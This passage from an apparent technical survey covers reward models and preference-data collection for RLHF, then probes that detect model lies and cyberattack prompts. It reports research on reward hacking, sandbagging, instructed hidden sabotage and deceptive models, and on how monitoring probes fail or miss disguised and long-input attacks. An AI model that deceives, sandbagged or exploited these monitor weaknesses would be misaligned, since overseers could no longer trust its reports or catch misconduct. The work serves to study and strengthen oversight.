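The source of the test responses mattered in this experiment, although Wen and colleagues had found little effect. The results probably differ because the two teams varied their reward models in different ways. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which should make a reward model worse on responses from any source, so almost any test will reveal the decline. This experiment trained reward models on different responses, which makes them good at judging different kinds of responses, so the result depends on which responses the test uses. Published reward models differ in their training data as well as in quality, so a developer comparing them is probably closer to the situation in this experiment.

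Variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves. In the first two passes, training on one of the five imperfect reward models raised the objective faster than training on the objective itself, which had lower variance than all five. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect reward models leveled off sooner, and the objective sometimes fell. High variance therefore helps most in short runs, and accuracy matters more as training continues.

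### Why no single ranking suits every policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models, A and B. Each gives a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes A's high-scoring response but almost never writes B's learns quickly from A. It learns almost nothing from B, because B gives nearly every response it produces the same score. A policy that sometimes writes B's high-scoring response but almost never writes A's learns quickly from B and almost nothing from A.

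The same dependence appeared with four public reward models and several small Pythia and Llama policies. The reward models' scores on the first RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and which reward model improved the objective most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in the objective. So a developer can't choose a reward model by variance alone either.

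A public leaderboard ranks reward models in a single order, which can't be right for every policy, however well its designers choose the prompts. This is a serious problem when even coverage is used to choose among good reward models for reinforcement learning. It is much less serious for rejecting bad reward models or for choosing one for best-of-n, where the evidence from 113 reward models is good.

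A developer can improve on the leaderboard by measuring variance, which requires no human labels. They can draw several responses to each training prompt from their own policy and measure how much each reward model's scores vary across them. The scores first have to be put on a common scale using a shared set of responses, because dividing each reward model's scores by their spread on the policy's own responses would make every variance equal to 1. Checking accuracy on the policy's responses does require labels, but only for the few reward models still under consideration.

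Shang and colleagues proposed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they are likely to do to a given policy. Ordinary accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but they argue that some errors are harmless and a few are helpful. If a response scores below the policy's starting average, its exact score usually matters little, because training will reduce its probability anyway. If the policy often writes mediocre responses, scoring those too low can speed up learning, because otherwise they may gain probability that should go to better ones. The revised measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but in some cases the correlation was still weak.

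Malik and colleagues recommend that developers train their own reward model with a top model's data and settings, starting from a model in their policy's lineage, instead of downloading the top model. Results from the nine well-matched reward models seem to support this advice, since even the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy as good as the rest. But all 17 runs used the same small policy, so it is uncertain how much a matching lineage would help a stronger one.

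## Should preference comparisons come from the current policy?

A developer who trains their own reward model, as Malik and colleagues recommend, has to choose which pairs of responses people will compare. That choice sets a reference distribution before validation begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the choice as an experimental design problem in which each new comparison should improve the estimated reward as much as possible, given a limited budget for labels.

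### Four ways to collect comparisons

The simplest way to collect comparisons is to build a fixed dataset. A pool of models answers each prompt, and annotators compare two of the answers. UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000 prompts, is one example. A fixed dataset can expose errors on any kind of response that some model in the pool writes, even if the developer's own policy has never written one. It is likely to miss responses that appear only after a policy has trained against this reward model.

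A developer can instead sample both responses in each comparison from the starting policy. The labels then cover that policy's ordinary mistakes in proportion to how often it makes them, but very few labels cover mistakes that are rare before optimization.

With repeated collection, the developer gets labels on the latest policy's responses after each round of optimization and retrains the reward model. The new labels expose the errors that the last round of optimization exploited, but they contain little information about failures the policy no longer produces.

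With active selection, the developer generates many candidate responses to each prompt, scores them with the current reward model, and sends annotators the pair that looks most useful. This can find rare errors with few comparisons. If each of 30 candidates has a 1% chance of being type D, the batch contains a D 26% of the time, and a rule that always includes the highest-scoring candidate would show it to an annotator. A rule that selects candidates with uncertain scores would miss D if the reward model were confidently wrong about it.

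In the four-type example, 1,000 comparisons would divide as follows. The table leaves out comparisons of B with C and of A with D.

| Source of the two responses | A against B or C | D against B or C | Two of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool that writes all four types equally often | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Both from the base policy | 414 | 14 | 334 |
| Both from the mildly optimized policy | 21 | 284 | 516 |
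| Both from the strongly optimized policy | 0 | 456 | 537 |
| One from the base policy, one from the strongly optimized policy | 106 | 450 | 110 |

Comparisons of D with B or C correct the proxy's error, but the base policy supplies only 14 of them. The strongly optimized policy supplies 456, but no comparisons of A with a better answer. If the developer retrained the reward model on those pairs alone, nothing in the data would stop it from overrating A, and the next policy could return to an old failure. In addition, more than half of the pairs contain two responses of the same type, which annotators can't reliably order. Taking one response from each policy largely avoids both problems.

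### How much the data must cover

Coverage measures how well the data represent what the final policy does. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it through the ratio that importance weighting uses:

coverage = the maximum, over prompts and responses, of (probability under the final policy) / (probability under the data).

With data from the base policy, coverage (lower is better) in the four-type example is 17 after mild optimization and 65 after strong optimization, both because of type D. Global coverage requires a limit on this number that holds for every possible policy, so every response needs some minimum probability in the data. In the example, that limit is 100, because a policy could write only type D responses. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the base policy.

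Song and colleagues prove that DPO, which learns only from the fixed comparisons, needs global coverage, while reinforcement learning against a reward model needs only local coverage. Both methods start from the same labels, but reinforcement learning also samples responses from the policy as it trains and uses them to calculate the KL penalty.

A small example adapted from their proof shows why this matters. Suppose the base policy generates each of two equally good responses half the time and never generates a third. DPO could produce a policy that generates the first two 45% of the time each and the third 10% of the time. DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses has changed, and that ratio is still one to one, so the loss is as low as it can be. But the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is infinite, because the base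 policy gave the third response no probability. Reinforcement learning would eventually sample the third response and incur the KL penalty.

For both methods, Song and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best policy by a multiple of

coverage × √(mean squared error of the reward on the data),

with global coverage for DPO and local coverage for reinforcement learning. The second result also assumes that the learned rewards have a maximum size R, which keeps the KL divergence at or below 2R/b. Song and colleagues acknowledge that local coverage can still be very poor, since a policy with a modest KL divergence can make some responses vastly more common.

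Sampling without new labels can't show that type D is overrated, because the reward model scores D at 3 however often the policy writes it. It can only limit how far the policy moves, but it still helped when Song and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to write summaries. Adding a KL penalty on unlabeled policy samples raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

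New labels help more, at least in theory. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many labels a learner needs to come within a distance ε of the best policy. With pairs from the starting policy alone, the number grows in the worst case like coverage/ε². With labels on each new policy's responses, it grows like coverage × log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many labels in the first case and twice as many in the second. Growth is slower in the second case because the first batch of labels moves the policy partway to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative.

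The proof assumes accurate labels and a simple family of policies that includes the best one. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampling design that a developer can compute before training, and prove that it needs only two rounds however poor the starting policy's coverage is. New samples therefore seem to help because they often cover the right responses, not because they are new.

### Rewards that worked for only one agent

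In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about relying on preference data from a single policy. They trained an agent on a learned reward in HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged simulated robot learns to run. They labeled pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, updated the reward and repeated the process. They then froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

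McKinney and colleagues gave the first agent between 1 million and 8 million training steps without changing the number of comparisons. With more steps, the first agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. The labeled clips covered the whole range from bad to good runs at 1 million steps, but came almost entirely from good runs at 8 million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward trained on good runs gave poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out behaving badly. The 8-million-step case resembles the 456-to-0 row of the table, where the data contain no comparisons of A with anything better.

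McKinney and colleagues did not find a significant effect of this kind in small grid worlds. In one of them, though, the first agent rarely visited one of two rooms, and the learned reward was sometimes spuriously high there. Averaging five separately trained rewards reduced those values, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. The tasks were simple, and the researchers caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale.

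This problem matters to anyone who trains another policy on the same reward model or restarts from the base policy in each round. A developer who keeps the trained policy and discards the reward model can ignore it.

### Collecting in rounds

Starting again from the base policy was the most reliable choice in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. When they continued from the latest policy, an overoptimized policy usually failed to recover, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the base means the reward model has to be accurate on ordinary base responses as well as the latest ones.

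Wolf and colleagues found an advantage in keeping every earlier comparison, but most of it apparently came from having more data. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, so by the fourth round the combined dataset was four times as large as the newest batch. When they drew a sample from all the rounds that was no larger than one batch, it did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Still, the developer has already paid for the old labels, and keeping them only adds some training time.

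In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting new labels. Their reward model takes the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) as input along with each response. After each training step, they update a small part of the reward model, treating the response it scores highest for a prompt as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. The win rate rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a chat benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries.

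The method can help a reward model interpret a changing policy's responses, but it adds no evidence about what people prefer. In the four-type example, response D would score highest and A lowest, so each update would reinforce the error. The reward model also depends on one policy's hidden states, which would make it harder to reuse with another. Huang and colleagues found that responses became more alike late in training and that the reward model gave them nearly identical scores. They added a loss term that spreads the scores apart, but it doesn't make the differences between the responses more meaningful.

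### Comparing new behavior with old

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses new labels to fix a reward that a person wrote. It keeps the original proxy and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between that policy's behavior and the behavior of a reference policy.
3. Add these preferences to all the earlier ones and refit the correction.

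The loss discourages correcting the original proxy on pairs it already ordered correctly. Where the proxy ordered a pair incorrectly, the loss favors lowering the worse behavior's score over raising the better one's. In the four-type example, this would lower D's score and leave B's and C's unchanged.

The paper reports tests in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with simulated preferences and three training runs per method. After two corrections, the method had a higher true reward than every alternative in every environment except traffic, where it tied with one. It also outperformed the reference policy in all four. One alternative learned a similar correction but compared two examples of the current policy's behavior, choosing pairs where its predictions were most uncertain. Even with the same loss, it needed more preferences in every environment except traffic. This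 is fairly direct evidence for pairing new behavior with old, as in the last row of the table.

New policies trained on the repaired rewards also did well, unlike the new agents in HalfCheetah. But in the glucose environment, outcomes eventually got worse when training ran longer than it had during the repair process. The repair had corrected errors that the policy had reached by then, and with more optimization the policy reached others.

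### Close calls or clear differences

Researchers disagree about which pairs an active selection rule should favor. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for pairs that are nearly tied, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) find that pairs with a large predicted difference in quality work better.

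A standard model of preferences helps to explain the disagreement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers the first response is p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference between the two true rewards. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that a comparison's information about the reward model's parameters depends on

p(1 − p) × (difference in how the parameters affect the two scores)².

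The first factor is largest for a tie, at 0.25, and falls to 0.05 when p is 95%. The second is small when two responses are nearly the same. A near-tie is therefore informative if the responses differ in substance, such as when one is clear but has an error and the other is correct but confusing. Two almost identical samples from one policy also tie but provide very little information.

If responses differed only along a single scale of quality, the second factor would be proportional to Δ². A pair would then provide the most information at p ≈ 92%, and a pair that annotators split 60 to 40 would provide about one-eleventh as much.

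Feng and colleagues use this analysis to improve on-policy sampling. Half the time, they draw both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, they draw one from a version of the policy pushed further from the base policy and one from a version pulled back toward it. In the four-type example, starting from the mildly optimized policy, the version pushed further would write D 39% of the time instead of 17%, and the version pulled back would write A 8% of the time instead of 1%. The idealized form of this scheme scales each pair's frequency in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), using the policy's own estimate of p, to make up for how little a pair's label usually reveals when p is near 0 or 1.

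They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, using a strong reward model in place of annotators. In the second round of collection, the scheme reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 at 35.2 for ordinary sampling. It matched the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training and labeling. Generating each pair took about 50% more computation, which is worthwhile if labels are the main expense.

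Melikidze and colleagues tested nine selection rules on the UltraFeedback prompts. Thirty models supplied candidate answers, and a language model supplied the labels. The table shows six of the rules. The first results column gives the gain in a reward model's RewardBench 2 score, from a starting value of 0.290. The second gives the average gain on four other benchmarks for a language model trained with DPO, from a starting value of 0.506.

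| Pair chosen for labeling | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two answers likely to be strong | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Likely best against likely worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Largest plausible difference | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a tiny one | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Pairing two strong answers did worse than pairing answers at random on both measures. Repeated collection may run into this problem, because a well-trained policy produces mostly strong answers. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either of the rules that favor large differences than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the results from the original UltraFeedback pairs, and random selection worked well for them, which suggests that variety matters more when training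 a reward model.

A narrow source of comparisons can be misleading. In the last row, comparing the same two models every time gave the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety. The style shortcut that researchers suspected in the first RewardBench may also have contributed.

These tests don't show how the reward models would hold up under optimization, but rules that look for large predicted differences offer some reason for optimism. In the four-type example, such a rule would pair D with A. The proxy predicts that annotators will prefer D 95% of the time, but they would choose it only about half the time, and retraining on those labels would lower D's score.

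### When older data are worth keeping

Whether the current policy's own responses are the best training data depends partly on how good that policy is. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own responses in each round. The same preference model labeled all the pairs. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

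| First round, then second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses, then own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did much better when it started with UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 gained almost nothing from any data. Sun and colleagues think a weak policy first needs varied examples because it seldom writes a good answer for annotators to prefer. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points,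 compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round after UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback.

Sun and colleagues also offer a rule for when to switch. The developer has the preference model compare the policy's responses with those in the fixed dataset, and trains on whichever source wins more often. The rule picked the better source in eight of nine cases, but it relies on the preference model being right. If that model overrates flattery, a flattering policy's responses will appear better than the dataset's.

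A developer can also use both sources in the same round. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, comparisons of the model's own responses, or a half-and-half mixture. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Tulu 3 8B SFT had a win rate of 14.2% with UltraFeedback, 15.2% with its own responses and 20.6% with the mixture. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the figures were 27.9%, 27.3% and 29.4%. All three conditions used the same number of comparisons, so more data can't explain the mixture's gain, although it could explain the gain in the four-round experiment.

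Llama's own responses gave better results than UltraFeedback on math (by 5.7 points) and programming (by 7.0), while UltraFeedback gave better results on creative writing and personal recommendations, by about 3 points each. Li and Khashabi suggest that the model's own responses work best where answers are clearly right or wrong, and that outside responses help where people have different tastes.

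In both studies a model supplied the labels, so neither shows whether people could reliably choose between two similar responses from the same policy. The results favor mixing when the policy is still weaker than the models that produced the older data, or when people will use it for open-ended writing as well as problems with definite answers. The HalfCheetah results also favor keeping older comparisons whenever a new policy will train on the same reward model. If none of these conditions applies, for example when a strong policy mainly writes code and nobody will reuse the reward model, a developer can reasonably spend most of the labeling budget on the current policy's responses. Even then, pairing some of them with base-policy responses would give annotators clearer choices.

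## Must a probe be trained on the monitored model's own behavior?

A probe that detects lies needs examples of a model lying and being honest. As with preference data, either the monitored model or someone else can write these examples. Who writes them could matter more for a probe, because a probe reads activations and not just words. A model's activations may be different when it generates a falsehood than when a developer types the same falsehood into its reply.

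### Why developers script the lies

To fit the simplest kind of probe, a developer runs the model over labeled transcripts and records the activations at one layer, which are a list of numbers x for each token. The probe consists of a list of weights, w, and a constant, b:

score = average over tokens of (w · x) + b.

Logistic regression chooses w and b so that 1/(1 + exp(−score)) is near 1 for lies and near 0 for honest replies. The developer then sets a threshold and treats any transcript scoring above it as a suspected lie. The language model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

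A few hundred examples can be enough to train a probe, but natural lies are hard to find. If a model lies in one reply out of 10,000, finding 500 lies means checking about 5 million replies, and the checker has to tell lies from honest mistakes. Developers therefore make their own examples by writing a false statement into the model's reply (prefilling), pressuring the model to lie and recording what it writes, or fine-tuning a model to conceal something. Pressure and fine-tuning produce on-policy text, but the model lies only because somebody arranged it, so even these examples can differ from the lies that worry developers most.

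*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes a prefilling method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The developer then prefills the same factual statement in both cases and records the activations on all but its last five tokens. Because the text is identical, the probe can separate the two cases only by how the instruction changed the activations.

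Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 in new settings such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The same method did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten datasets of that model's own responses. On one dataset where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows, it was 0.374, worse than guessing.

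### Does on-policy training fix the problem?

One explanation for such failures is distribution mismatch. A probe trained on off-policy lies may learn features that don't identify the model's own lies, in which case on-policy training examples should fix the problem.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this directly at the research group FAR.AI in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They took a dataset of truthful and deceptive replies written by people or leading commercial models, and had Llama models write their own versions. They then trained probes on the original replies and on the Llama-written ones, and tested each probe on both sets. The results for false alarms on truthful replies follow.

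| Probe trained on | Probe used on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Others' replies | Others' replies | Lowest for both the 8B and 70B models |
| Others' replies | The model's own replies | Highest for both, and above half for the 8B model at strict settings |
| The model's own replies | Others' replies | Nearly as bad as the worst case for the 70B model |
| The model's own replies | The model's own replies | Low for the 70B model unless the probe had to catch more than 90% of lies |

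Mismatched authorship between the training and test replies caused false alarms in either direction, so on-policy examples have no special advantage here beyond matching the replies the probe will monitor. The other writers' replies were also terse, so authorship wasn't the only difference. Changing the subject caused false alarms too, even when the training and test replies were both off-policy. For Qwen models, probes trained on a different dataset of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when set to catch 90% of the deceptive ones.

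Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found that on-policy examples were not enough for their detectors to generalize. They elicited lies from open-weight models in 12 settings, fine-tuned Gemma 3 detectors on half of the lie types to answer "Did you lie?" about a transcript, and tested them on the rest. These detectors differ from probes because fine-tuning changes how the model processes the text, whereas a probe only reads activations from an unchanged model.

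AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on unseen types, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another, in which a model played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. This failure to generalize occurred with on-policy data, so off-policy data can't have caused it. However, a fine-tuned model has far more adjustable parameters than a linear probe, so it may have been more prone to memorize the surface features of each setting.

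Off-policy training can also succeed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), by a second FAR.AI team, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the assistant knowingly said something false. The monitored models had written at most 3% of the transcripts, and most of the models had written none. The team tested the resulting probes on steps that agents had written themselves while working through long tasks. Some of the agents had also been instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe separated side-task steps from innocent ones with an AUROC of 0.987.

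This result shows that a probe need not be trained on the monitored model's own words, at least for instructed sabotage. It doesn't show that off-policy data work as well as on-policy data, because the team didn't train a probe on an equally large on-policy set. The method may also have reduced the mismatch between the training data and the monitored transcripts. After each step, the team added a question (such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for) and a prefilled answer, and the probe read only that exchange. Most of the training transcripts ended with a similar exchange, so the text the probe read resembled its training data even when the preceding transcript was new.

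### What a probe learns instead of lying

A probe can use anything that distinguishes the lies from the honest replies in its training data. Suppose every honest example follows the user's instructions and every lie breaks them. A probe that detects disobedience then fits the data as well as one that detects falsehood. More examples of the same kind, on-policy or not, can't separate the two. The developer needs some true replies that break the instructions and some false ones that follow them.

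von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this with role-play. They asked three models factual questions, both as an ordinary assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who denies that the Earth circles the Sun. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says. The models wrote all 8,916 answers themselves, but a probe could identify every lie just by recognizing the character's system prompt. To prevent this, the team also placed the true and false answers under the same character's prompt.

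The last column of the table comes from a separate test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. The second row shows a probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) that reads the model's activations while the model answers the question in the paper's title. All figures are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
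|---|---|---|---|
| Identical facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's own answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Prefilled true and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Prefilled facts, plus questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on the model's own answers did worst when the prompts matched, and the best probe had seen only prefilled text. The best probe differs from the one in the row above mainly in the added questions, though it also covers a third subject. von Klinski and colleagues designed those questions to break the link between truth and obedience, so the perfect score in the last column is expected. The result under the character's prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the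 "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, yet its AUROC under the character's prompt was only 0.171.

An on-policy test set was also misleadingly reassuring here. In the first column, where every answer appears under the prompt that produced it, all four probes seem to work fairly well.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on each of several kinds of truth and tested it on the others. Probes for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics transferred well to one another, but did little better than guessing (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. Those lies were on-policy, and a probe trained on them did poorly on the other kinds of truth.

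One probe transferred at about 0.28, well below chance. Its training data came from a setting where the user asks for false statements, so a true statement defies expectations and counts as a lie. A probe that learned to associate truth with lying there would rank ordinary true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones. The low score therefore reflects the dataset's definition of a lie as well as any weakness of probes.

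Ying and colleagues could account for almost all of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with one quantity. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, it is

similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √[(w₁ · Σw₁) × (w₂ · Σw₂)],

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores over the test cases. The ordinary angle between the weights, which ignores how activations vary in those cases, explained only 56%. The similarity measure needs a probe already trained on the test domain, so it explains a failure better than it predicts one.

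### Variety, quantity and capacity

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did well on every one. The activations evidently contained a signal that worked in all of the domains, but training on a single domain was not enough to find it. Natarajan and colleagues found something similar when they trained a probe on part of each of their ten datasets. AUROC on the held-out part was at least 0.993 in nine of them.

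Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes to see which choices matter. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on the worst dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers used the test results to identify the best instructions for each dataset, which a developer couldn't do in advance. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on separate data, raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721.

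How much variety in the training data helps seems to depend on what the probe detects. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions, testing each on several kinds of conversation. Probes trained without the tested kind still achieved 95% of the full improvement for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only about two-thirds for instruction-following. Lying seems more like instruction-following in this respect, because detectors transfer poorly between types of lies.

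Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several types of lies did not improve results on unseen types, which seems to conflict with the success of broad training elsewhere. But Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain in its test, so it didn't have to generalize to a new one. The FIBS probes did have to generalize to new domains, but they had far more data than the roughly 5,000 examples in each of Hopkins and colleagues' training runs. Their accuracy kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. The FIBS team drew equally from all 28 sources at every size, so the experiment shows that more data helped but doesn't show how much the variety contributed.

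The probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can represent, made less difference for most of the larger models. On those models, four FIBS designs, ranging from a set of linear probes to a small transformer, scored within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear design scored 0.89 and two designs that read many layers and tokens scored 0.98.

Restricting a probe can also help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* limited a linear probe to a few of the main directions in which the training activations vary. With the right directions, the probe nearly matched one trained on the test data. The directions an unrestricted probe weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training set. Using a language model to judge each direction from examples closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible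 choice of directions on one dataset, but only 25% on another.

### Doubtful labels

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer could be sincere.

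If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, even a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 1 − e. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a stronger model reviewed them, and an error rate that high would limit a perfect detector to 0.75. Random errors can't explain their results, though, because detectors trained on the corrected labels reached 0.95 on familiar lie types. Systematic errors might explain them. If the labels in one setting really mark agreement with the user, a detector can learn to detect agreement and score very well there, then fail where the labels mark something else.

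Cooney and colleagues tried to get more reliable labels by training 13 models with hidden beliefs that appear in their written reasoning. One of them believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. They compared the prefilled recipe with their own "Did you lie?" probe, which is trained on answers the model generates. On lies that models told because of a prompt, the prefilled recipe had a median AUROC of 0.91 and the "Did you lie?" probe had 0.87. On the lies of the specially trained models, both had a median of 0.75.

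On-policy examples gave no advantage in ranking these cases. But the examples came from prompted lies, so neither probe was built using lies that resulted from the model's training. The test also relies on written reasoning to check beliefs, so it covers only models that reveal their beliefs somewhere. Their lies may be easier to detect than better-hidden ones.

### Long inputs and Gemini's probes

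Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes classify users' prompts, not text written by the monitored model, so they don't test whether a probe must be trained on that model's own behavior. They do show how other kinds of shift affect a probe. Kramár and colleagues made every test set differ from the training data in some way, and long inputs caused the most dramatic failures. The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless long inputs flagged.

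| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention within short sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
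| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole input can hide a short attack, since 1,000 malicious tokens among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code make up only about 0.1% of the average. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer input has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, an input of 900,000 harmless tokens would trigger at least one 59% of the time. A compromise is to average the scores within windows of ten tokens and take the highest average, which reduces the influence of an isolated odd token.

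Training on long inputs worked about as well as the sliding windows but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A developer who knows how inputs will change can therefore sometimes design the probe to tolerate the change instead of collecting data for it. Kramár and colleagues still found that they needed varied training data. Theirs included conversations that turned malicious over several messages and harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

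Misses on disguised attacks were harder to fix. When another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the sliding-window probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 20.7%. The one design with a low miss rate on these attacks also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either classifier alone, but such combinations did not solve the problem of adaptive attackers.

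### Which honest cases set the threshold?

To set a threshold, developers usually run the probe on a reference set of harmless cases and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed. The 1% rate holds for cases like those in that set. The Llama 8B probe flagged more than half of the model's own truthful replies when its threshold came from replies by other writers.

Small decisions about the reference set can have large effects on a probe's measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had mistakenly taken the top 1% of tokens pooled from all the reference replies, instead of the top 1% of replies. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

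A strict threshold can also make a probe with some ranking ability look useless. On the specially trained models, the prefilled recipe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, where balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about one lie in twelve and have a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would give 0.68. The threshold could therefore account for most of the apparent drop to chance.

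How strict the threshold should be depends on how rare lies are. If b is the share of replies that are lies, t the share of lies caught and f the share of honest replies flagged, then

share of alarms that are real = (b × t) / [b × t + (1 − b) × f].

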